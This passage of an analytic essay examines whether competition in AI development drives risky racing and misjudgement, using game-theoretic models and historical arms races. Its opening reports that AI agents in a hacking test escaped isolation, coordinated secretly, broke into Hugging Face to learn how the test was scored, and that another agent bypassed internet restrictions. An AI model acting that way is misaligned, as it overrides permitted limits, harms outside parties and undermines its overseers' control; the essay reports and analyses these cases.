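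The summer's accidents are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

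Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. It also shows that a competitor can harm outsiders before anyone has won the race. OpenAI could still stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control. A laboratory without rivals could also fail to isolate a test, so the incident does not prove that competition was to blame. Proving that would require evidence that OpenAI skipped a precaution to save time.

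The laboratories then paused some of their work, which the simplest accounts of a race rule out. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader halt to work with its most capable models (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*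 (2026).

These companies stopped without a legal requirement or any treaty or formal agreement with their rivals, so the pauses are strong evidence against the claim that racers cannot stop. They also fit the formal models reasonably well, because an accident raises the risk a developer perceives and can raise it enough that racing is no longer in the developer's interest.

They are weaker evidence that developers will stop in time. The companies acted under heavy public scrutiny after their systems had caused harm, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted the large training run, and the agent that prompted the wider halt bypassed its restrictions less than three weeks after that. Two leading competitors also slowed down in the same month, so each had less to lose. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive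 strategic advantage would have much more to lose by pausing.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed his company to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Each company's commitment made the other's easier, as in the range where a pause depends on trust.

### Falling behind as a safety risk

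A state that slows down may leave the most powerful AI to a less careful rival. Suppose the rival, if left alone, would run a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A more careful state, which would run a 5 per cent risk, joins the race and has a 60 per cent chance of winning. In this example, its joining lowers the overall risk from 15 to 9 per cent.

The result changes if joining the race makes both sides hurry. If the careful state's risk rose to 10 per cent and the rival's to 25 per cent, the overall risk would be 16 per cent, slightly worse than if the careful state had stayed out. The disagreement is partly factual, because the answer depends on how careless the rival would be if left alone and how strongly it would react to competition. American officials have little evidence about either in China's case.

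Leopold Aschenbrenner wants a country that is well ahead to "cash in" part of its lead, spend the time on alignment and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. In the 2013 model, a leader with a large enough lead takes no risks, which partly supports his view. Anthropic's revised policy also implies that a significant lead makes a pause easier. But a country has to race to build such a lead, and the race is dangerous while its rivals are still close.

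Rendall and colleagues add that the plan requires China to accept its defeat without attacking first, and the American government to use its lead to work on safety. They doubt that the government would do this, because the Trump administration has pursued dominance with little visible concern for alignment. Leaders who had raced for years out of fear of China might also find it hard to believe they were far enough ahead to slow down.

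A state that falls behind also faces more ordinary dangers, such as having to defend power grids and hospitals with older models than its attackers use. This is a good reason to adopt defensive tools quickly, but a state can do that without trying to be first to superintelligence.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, makes a different argument for speed in the same volume as Brundage's chapter. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have and may go to war over a misunderstanding. A faster transition would shorten that period, provided governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of data centres. The race models support her case for openness when luck plays a large part or the states turn out to be far apart. If the states are close and the better performer nearly always wins,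 each side could learn from the same openness how little safety it has to give up to overtake the other.

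## How competition leads leaders to misjudge what is achievable

A government that overrates its chance of winning a race for superintelligence will accept a higher risk of catastrophe than it would if it knew the real odds. Critics of the race argue that competition causes such errors. That claim is easier to judge if leaders' beliefs are considered separately, because leaders can be right about one and wrong about another. A president may correctly expect AI to change warfare, for instance, but wrongly believe that China is about to win.

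| Belief | If leaders' estimate is too high | If it is too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI can do | They take large risks for a decisive advantage that nobody can get | They leave networks exposed and forces out of date |
| What the rival has | They race against a programme that doesn't exist | A rival's breakthrough takes them by surprise |
| How well the winner could control its AI | They field a system they can't correct | They hold back useful systems that are safe enough |

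Racing for dominance makes sense only to those who believe that AI will be powerful enough to decide the contest, that the rival is close enough to win it, and that the winner will be able to control what it builds. Officials and executives who have staked a budget or a career on the race have a reason to believe all three.

### False optimism

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information to their existing beliefs and tend to see a rival's behaviour as more unified and better planned than it is. An American official who expects a secret Chinese project may therefore treat one executive's talk of superintelligence as state policy, when the executive may only want to impress investors.

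Stephen Van Evera found in *Causes of War* (1999) that some false optimism about relative strength came before every major war since 1740. This doesn't show that optimism caused the wars, because leaders may have been just as optimistic in crises that ended peacefully. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), Dominic Johnson explains such optimism by the tendency of mentally healthy people to overrate their abilities and their control over events. In a 2006 experiment by Johnson and his colleagues, volunteers playing a war game overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Heads of government might do better than the volunteers because they have intelligence staff to correct them, provided the staff are willing to tell them what they don't want to hear.

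Supporters of racing usually warn that the rival is strong, which looks like the opposite of false optimism. In 2011, Johnson and Dominic Tierney suggested a way to reconcile the two, which is that people weigh evidence fairly openly while deciding whether to act but become more confident once they have committed. Officials might therefore exaggerate the rival's strength while asking for money to race, and their own prospects after they get it. This is plausible, but a theory that allows for both errors can explain almost any mistake after the fact.

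### When both sides expect to win

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree about who would probably win should be able to divide what they are disputing in a way that both prefer to war.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 15. If both think the odds are even, each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 35 is better for both than war. If each instead thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 70 − 15 = 55 and demands at least that much. The two demands add up to 110, so no division can satisfy both.

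| Each side's believed chance of winning | Least each will accept | Room for a bargain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 35 | 30 |
| 60% | 45 | 10 |
| 65% | 50 | Only an equal split works |
| 70% | 55 | None |

The greater the losses from a war, the more leaders can overestimate their chances of winning and still reach a settlement. If a nuclear war meant losses of 60 for each side, two governments that both expect a 70 per cent chance of winning would each accept as little as 10. But if both also came to believe that AI defences had cut their own losses back to 15, there would again be no settlement that both would accept. Overestimating AI defences can therefore be as dangerous as overestimating one's chance of victory.

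The two governments could in principle compare their evidence and correct their estimates. Fearon argues that they don't because each has an incentive to mislead the other. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong state may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. If it has found a flaw in the rival's air-defence network, for example, revealing the flaw would let the rival repair it. In this account, rational leaders can still go to war because each draws sensible conclusions from information the other lacks. Jervis and Johnson add that leaders may remain overconfident even when they have the same information, so more openness would solve only part of the problem.

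Disagreement about the odds doesn't make war certain. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

States can also fight when their estimates are correct, so a war over AI would not prove that anyone had misjudged. Suppose the odds are even today, but both sides know that the leader's AI will soon raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. The laggard can expect 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting now. Later, the leader would refuse any deal that gave it less than 90 − 15 = 75, which would leave the laggard with at most 25. A promise of 35 would prevent the war, but nothing would hold the leader to it once it was stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's model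 to superintelligence, gives this commitment problem more weight than private information.

In Fearon's arithmetic, each side's demands depend only on what it believes the odds to be. Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues in Kreps and colleagues' volume that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. A government that fears a disarming strike might attack its rival's data centres even if such a strike is technically impossible. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He concedes that Washington has little influence over expectations compared with companies that need to attract investment, but officials who promise "decisive military superiority" are not following his advice. Mueller also finds some reassurance in leaders' tendency to avoid wars they know to be very risky.

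### Where wrong estimates come from

Secrecy can hide a state's own weaknesses as well as its rival's strengths. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon finds this problem reassuring in one respect, because if both governments suspect that hackers are inside their networks, both will doubt that a complicated operation would work and may hesitate to start one. Uncertainty is therefore most dangerous when leaders don't realise how little they know. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to publicise them, but add that a state could hide military work behind civilian projects.

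Many of the estimates that reach leaders come from people who benefit if AI looks decisive. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how developers constantly promote the prospect of AGI, while public debate treats AI as inevitable and essential to American dominance. Inside government, an office that runs AI projects competes for money with offices that buy ships and aircraft, so it also benefits from high expectations for AI.

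However, having an interest in an estimate doesn't make it wrong. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have predicted well. But executives can test their own products privately before making predictions about them, and they have no comparable evidence about whether those products would win a war.

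Officials who can't watch a rival's forces at work may rely on test scores instead. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI's capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. Even an accurate score can mislead. Suppose a model labels 99 per cent of objects correctly, and an army uses it to find 100 missile launchers among 100,000 objects. The model finds 99 of the launchers but also flags 999 harmless objects, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are real. The enemy will probably add decoys that the testers never thought of.

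Low scores can mislead too. Todd admits he once failed to appreciate that, when scores double at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. An official might dismiss a rival's model because it scores 4 per cent, when the model may be only three doublings away from 32 per cent.

Miles Brundage warns in his chapter that AI's mix of civilian and military uses could encourage countries to assume the worst about a rival's progress and intentions. Some caution is sensible. If there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a secret superintelligence project, and a Chinese victory would be a disaster, the United States has good reason to prepare. But it would be a mistake to treat the 10 per cent as a certainty. An American crash programme might then persuade China to begin the project that Washington feared, and American officials would think they had been right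 all along.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It can make careful debate about safety look like delay, and it makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence did not support the common view that China was racing the United States to superintelligence. The language has since become stronger. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as claiming in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

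Such language leaves little room for partial success or a second chance. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares it to religious prophecy about the end of the world. If AGI could solve every other scientific problem, building it would be the only problem that mattered. People who fear AI may have contributed to this way of thinking. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that activists who warned that AGI was close wanted to slow its development but sped it up.

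A vivid forecast can quickly reach a government's most senior leaders. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone. The following month, Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it while discussing the AI arms race with China in an interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. By the end of the year, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence.

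A government that had treated 2027 as a deadline would have rushed to meet a date that the forecasters themselves soon abandoned. Still, the scenario was closer to reality than many of its critics expected. Todd reports that AI has since advanced 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario described.

Pressure on doubters can keep leaders from correcting any of these errors. Van Evera argued in *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (2002) that organisations resist evaluation because it threatens jobs and budgets, so they tend to weaken or push out evaluators. Hegseth's cuts to the testing office and his threat of budget reviews for exercises without AI fit this pattern. Suppose five advisers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw in a plan. If they all speak freely, the leader has an 83 per cent chance of hearing about it. If each adviser who notices the flaw has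 only a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it, the leader's chance falls to 27 per cent.

There is little direct evidence that this is happening with AI. The public facts concern incentives, and they include no case of an adviser dropping an objection under pressure. Government auditors still publish criticism, and 17 former national security officials openly opposed the ruling against Anthropic, though former officials have less to lose than serving ones.

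### The hope of a controlled victory

A government could judge both the technology and its rival correctly and still overestimate its ability to control its own AI. In 2024, a strategy that Dario Amodei called the "entente" was gaining support among American and allied officials and technologists. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build the most powerful AI first, then use its lead to set the terms for everyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argued that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, which made this a suicide race whose winner would lose control along with everyone else.

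Whether Tegmark is right depends on whether researchers learn to control AGI before anyone builds it. If they do, a controlled victory is possible. Some supporters of racing take this problem into account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wants to use part of a lead to work on alignment. But this assumes that leaders will recognise when to slow down and will still be far enough ahead to do it. Tegmark has also described a camp of safety researchers who think superintelligence is inevitable and therefore want their own group to build it. People who believe this have no reason to look closely at the option of stopping.

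The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence of misplaced confidence, because OpenAI had thought its agents were isolated. But OpenAI could still stop the agents, so the episode doesn't prove Tegmark's claim about much more capable systems. Tegmark is also an interested party, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

### Whether a faster, more open race would help

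Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory of misperception. She wants a faster transition to AGI, so that states spend less time guessing about one another's half-finished systems. As a precedent, she cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Once it arrived, it might help prevent wars, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

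Suppose the risk of a serious miscalculation is 3 per cent a year. The chance of at least one is then about 46 per cent over 20 years, but only 14 per cent over five. This supports Kreps as long as the race doesn't make each year much more dangerous. If racing raised the annual risk to 12 per cent, the chance over five years would be 47 per cent, about the same as over 20 years at the lower rate.

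Her argument also requires both sides to be open about their progress. Kreps acknowledges that a state which reveals its work while its rival hides may fall behind, and that some governments would prefer secrecy. This is a particular problem in a race for dominance, because a government that thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive has the strongest reason to hide it. The volume's editors also ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely.

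Companies may stay partly open about their AI work because they want publicity and customers. This openness would help governments judge what their rivals have, but would reveal less about what those rivals intend to do. It would not show whether anyone could control the finished system.

### When caution was the mistake

Sceptics of rapid AI progress have a poor recent record. In 2021 forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, by June 2022, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was about 50 per cent.

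The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). For four AI results that later came true, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. The forecasters plainly expected too little progress, but these count as fewer than four independent mistakes because a single burst of progress in language models could have produced all four results.

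AI progress continued to outpace forecasts in 2025 and 2026. Even Todd, who had argued early in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, found he had been too cautious. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the result.

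Optimists have made large mistakes too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists many similar cases, but it leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't be used to estimate how often optimists are wrong.

These errors matter for defence planning because officials who trusted the cautious forecasts would have been late to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. They don't show that forecasts of military dominance are also too cautious. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in technologies that need factories and heavy equipment. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable power would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect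 on economic growth and employment so far. People have recently underestimated what AI can do in tests, but not how quickly it changes the economy. Military power depends on both, and a planner who assumed that everything would happen sooner than expected could be badly wrong about weapons production.

### Does racing cause the errors?

Racing and misjudgement could occur together even if racing doesn't cause the misjudgement. Leaders may start a race because they already overestimate AI. Rapid progress could also cause both, by alarming governments and overtaking forecasts. The tournament's participants were trying to be accurate and had no rival country to beat, yet they were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen. Competition can also improve judgement, because a government with a strong rival has more reason to fund good intelligence and to test its own systems against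 an opponent.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same evidence about an AI system, tell only one group that China was about to match it, and ask both to estimate what the system could do and how reliably its operators could control it. Higher estimates from the group told about China would be evidence that competition distorts beliefs. If the estimates were the same but that group was more willing to deploy the system, competition would have changed how much risk officials accept rather than their judgement of the system. Hegseth's memorandum is consistent with either explanation, because he openly preferred the risk of "imperfect alignment" to the risk of delay.

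Forecasting tournaments would help test, outside the laboratory, whether racing causes misjudgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of who was accurate. Defence officials could compete against outsiders who have nothing to gain from the race. If racing does cause misjudgement, the officials should do worse as the rivalry intensifies, and they should tend to overestimate how decisive AI will be, how close their rival is and how easy AI will be to control. If they did as well as the outsiders throughout, the case against racing would lose one of its main arguments.

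The most direct evidence would be a series of drafts in which an agency raised its estimate after political pressure but without new information. Governments usually keep such drafts secret for decades, so historians can look for them only in races that ended long ago.

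## Earlier technology races and what their leaders got wrong

Governments have released many of the secret estimates behind earlier races, so historians can now check what leaders believed against what was true. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that American experts twice "sprinted" for a weapon when they didn't need to, first for the atomic bomb and then for long-range missiles. In three cases from the 1980s, leaders made other kinds of errors, misjudging what a technology could do or what a rival intended.

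### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The evidence was thin, but the worry was reasonable because Germany had excellent physicists and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project did so mainly because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

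Hitler decided against a large atomic bomb programme in June 1942, according to Belfield and Ruhl. His armaments minister and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof, and got it that November when an American team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

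The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the German threat had gone. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. By then the project had other purposes, so it continued even after the fear that started it, of a German bomb, had proved mistaken.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists, given what they knew, were right to push for the bomb in 1942, but they fault the intelligence available at the time. Better information might have freed resources worth 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, and Soviet spies would have had less to steal.

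American analysts today know far more about Chinese AI than Groves knew about German physics, because they can download Chinese models and test them. But they would know little more about a secret state programme than he did about Germany's. The momentum that kept the Manhattan Project going in 1944 may also be stronger in AI, since companies with paying customers would keep building better models even if China gave up.

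### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret CIA history that the agency released in 2011, reports that a CIA paper accepted this claim as fact in June 1959. The history also compares the forecasts of February 1960 with the numbers that analysts established later.

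| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The moderate forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high. Analysts had already stopped assuming a Soviet crash programme because the Soviets had carried out only 25 missile tests by August 1959, fewer than the 30 to 40 an expert panel had expected. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, since analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build and not just what they could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimate to get a smaller number.

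American analysts understood the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, fairly well but misjudged what Soviet leaders would do with it. Because the Soviets kept testing the missile, the analysts assumed they would deploy it widely. But it was enormous, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so Soviet leaders chose to build only a few and wait for a better design.

There were signs that the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too high. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, estimated that building a force of the predicted size might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find them. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Air Force intelligence replied that the United States was missing the evidence. Nobody could refute this, because American spy planes had not photographed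 large parts of the Soviet Union.

The services' estimates also matched their budget interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The director of the CIA favored 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, said 200. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate served each service's short-term interests. Yet even the lowest forecast was more than twice the real figure, so self-interest can't explain the whole error. The Army and Navy had also forecast 50 launchers for mid-1961, according to the CIA memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), but the Soviet Union had only four by then.

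Satellite photographs, which began in August 1960, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, settled the matter. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, as recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield and Ruhl quote, remembered the figure as "exactly four", but that number comes from later analysis. The Air Force still estimated about 50. One of its reasons, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), was that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" pointed to a large missile force. This reasoning was circular, because the supposed force was also a reason to fear the policy.

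John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and then greatly expanded the American missile force. The United States also lost a spy plane searching for Soviet missiles on 1 May 1960, which wrecked a summit in Paris. Belief in the gap did not create the American ICBM programme, which had had top priority since 1955. Leaders who prepared for a Soviet missile build-up were right that it would come, but they expected it several years too early. A later estimate from the Office of the Historian gives 205 to 235 Soviet launchers for mid-1964.

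Company announcements about AI resemble Khrushchev's missile boasts, except that customers can test a released model within hours, while no American could test the Soviet SS-6 missile. But the harder question in 1960 was what the Soviet Union would choose to deploy, and good test scores for Chinese models don't show what China will choose to deploy.

### Japan and Strategic Computing

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, promising computers that could reason. In 1983 the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that Japan was about to take over a technology Americans had invented. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade, which gave Congress reason to listen but was weak evidence that Japan would also lead in reasoning software.

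The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, responded with a programme to create "machine intelligence". Its official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million and specified three demonstrations.

| Demonstration | What DARPA wanted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous vehicle | Cross up to 50 km of country at speeds of up to 60 km/h | DARPA cancelled it, but university research on self-driving vehicles continued |
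| Pilot's associate | Do routine cockpit tasks and spot early signs of a malfunction | Produced useful parts before DARPA cancelled it |
| Naval battle management | Help commanders of a carrier group to plan | The Navy got two working planning systems |

The planners estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million. They expected faster chips to arrive in time for new computer designs, and those designs to arrive in time for better AI software.

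*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, puts the final cost of the programme of that name at $1 billion over about a decade. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and the programme helped make computers with many processors practical. The book also repeats a claim that the use of DART, a piece of logistics software, in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything the programme had spent on AI. But DARPA never combined the programme's parts into the general machine intelligence it had promised.

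Fear of Japan helped the programme get through Congress, although Robert Cooper, the DARPA director who promoted it, didn't share that fear. He had visited Japan and decided that its researchers were well behind and on the wrong path. He later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with politicians. His colleague Robert Kahn had already cited Japanese competition in the first proposal, in 1982. Anyone who read only the public testimony would conclude that DARPA's leaders had misjudged Japan, but at least one of them had judged it correctly and not said so.

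Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, and Robert Everett, who ran the research organisation MITRE, doubted that AI was as ready as the plan assumed. Their dissent appeared in a generally favourable advisory report in December 1984, a year after Congress approved the money.

By the late 1980s DARPA's managers saw that they would not reach the original goal. They moved the money to high-performance computing without announcing a failure, and Roland and Shiman fault Congress for never demanding an explanation. Japan's project ended in 1992. Its benefits included training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a New York Times article that Watkins summarises. The American lead in AI had grown by then, though several other programmes contributed to that growth.

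*ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. The vehicle's later history supports this, since DARPA was right that machines could drive themselves but badly wrong about when. Five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile DARPA desert course in 2005, 22 years after the plan.

Although this case involved AI, it is a poor guide to what today's models can do, because DARPA was paying for abilities that did not exist, whereas companies now sell models that write software and find security flaws. Private investors now supply most of the money, so a disappointed Congress could no longer end the research, as it could have in 1984. Cooper's method of selling a programme would work just as well today with China in place of Japan.

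### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Reagan asked scientists in March 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to find ways of shooting them down, including lasers in space. The physicist Edward Teller, who helped encourage the effort, promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. In December 1983 he told Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering work. Roy Woodruff, who managed the research, thought this was seriously misleading and tried to correct it.

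Many Pentagon officials didn't believe a shield would work. Roland and Shiman count Cooper and his superior, Richard DeLauer, among the doubters. The White House feared that they and others would stifle the programme, so it gave SDI its own office, which also cut the programme off from the people best placed to correct it. Officials then added $400 million to the $1.6 billion of missile-defence research already under way, to reach a total that matched the president's language.

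A panel of the American Physical Society reported in 1987 that scientists would need a decade or more of research to find out whether lasers and particle beams could stop ballistic missiles, as the Strategic Defense Initiative intended. The X-ray laser never became a weapon. The U.S. government had spent about $30 billion on the program by 1993, when Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the office that ran it and shifted its work mainly to defending against shorter-range missiles.

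Soviet leaders took the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if SDI stayed in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Supporters of SDI argue that its threat brought the Soviet Union into arms negotiations. Pavel Podvig examined Soviet documents and reported in a 2017 article that they gave this claim little support. He found that Soviet experts concluded fairly soon that cheaper countermeasures would be enough.

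The Army had even planned to deceive Moscow about its early interception tests by setting off an explosion if the interceptor narrowly missed. The Government Accountability Office found in 1994 that this plan had not affected the successful 1984 test, though the Army had made the target easier to detect. Belfield and Ruhl report a similar worry about AI from the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are easy to fake and that a rival may spend heavily trying to copy something that doesn't work.

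Of the five cases, SDI is the closest precedent for the hope that a technical lead will overcome a nuclear deterrent. Customers can try frontier AI for themselves, which they could not do with a space laser. But when military uses of AI are secret, politicians again have to rely on the people who run the programme to tell them whether it works.

### Operation RYaN

The Soviet Union made similar mistakes. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike and ordered them to work with military intelligence to look for signs of it. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet leaders pointed to the American military build-up and to plans for new missiles in West Germany that could reach the Soviet Union within minutes. They also remembered Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

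Moscow told KGB officers in London to count lit windows at the Ministry of Defence and to find out whether the price paid to blood donors was rising, although British donors are unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain, said that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation.

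The KGB also had a computer model, which a US presidential advisory board described in a 1990 report (declassified in 2015). The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

Even if that number was accurate, it measured only relative strength, and a country can be twice as strong as its rival without planning to attack it. No evidence has emerged that Reagan intended a surprise strike, but the model had no direct way to measure his intentions.

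In November 1983, NATO forces rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet military put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. American analysts reported in 1984 that Soviet leaders had no genuine fear of imminent war. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that report far too confident and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disagreed in 2020, arguing that the danger was much smaller and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

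RYaN continued after the fear that produced it had faded, and ended only in 1991. Public tests of AI models would do little to prevent a similar misjudgment of intentions.

### When the optimists were right

The Manhattan Project was a mistaken response to Germany, but its backers were right that the bomb would work. They underestimated its power, its cost and the time it would take to build. In 1941 a British committee predicted that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, put the cost at $400 million. The project took until July 1945 and cost nearly $2 billion, and the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff and a self-described expert in explosives,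 told Harry Truman that the bomb would never go off.

American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. On 20 September 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, built with help from stolen American designs.

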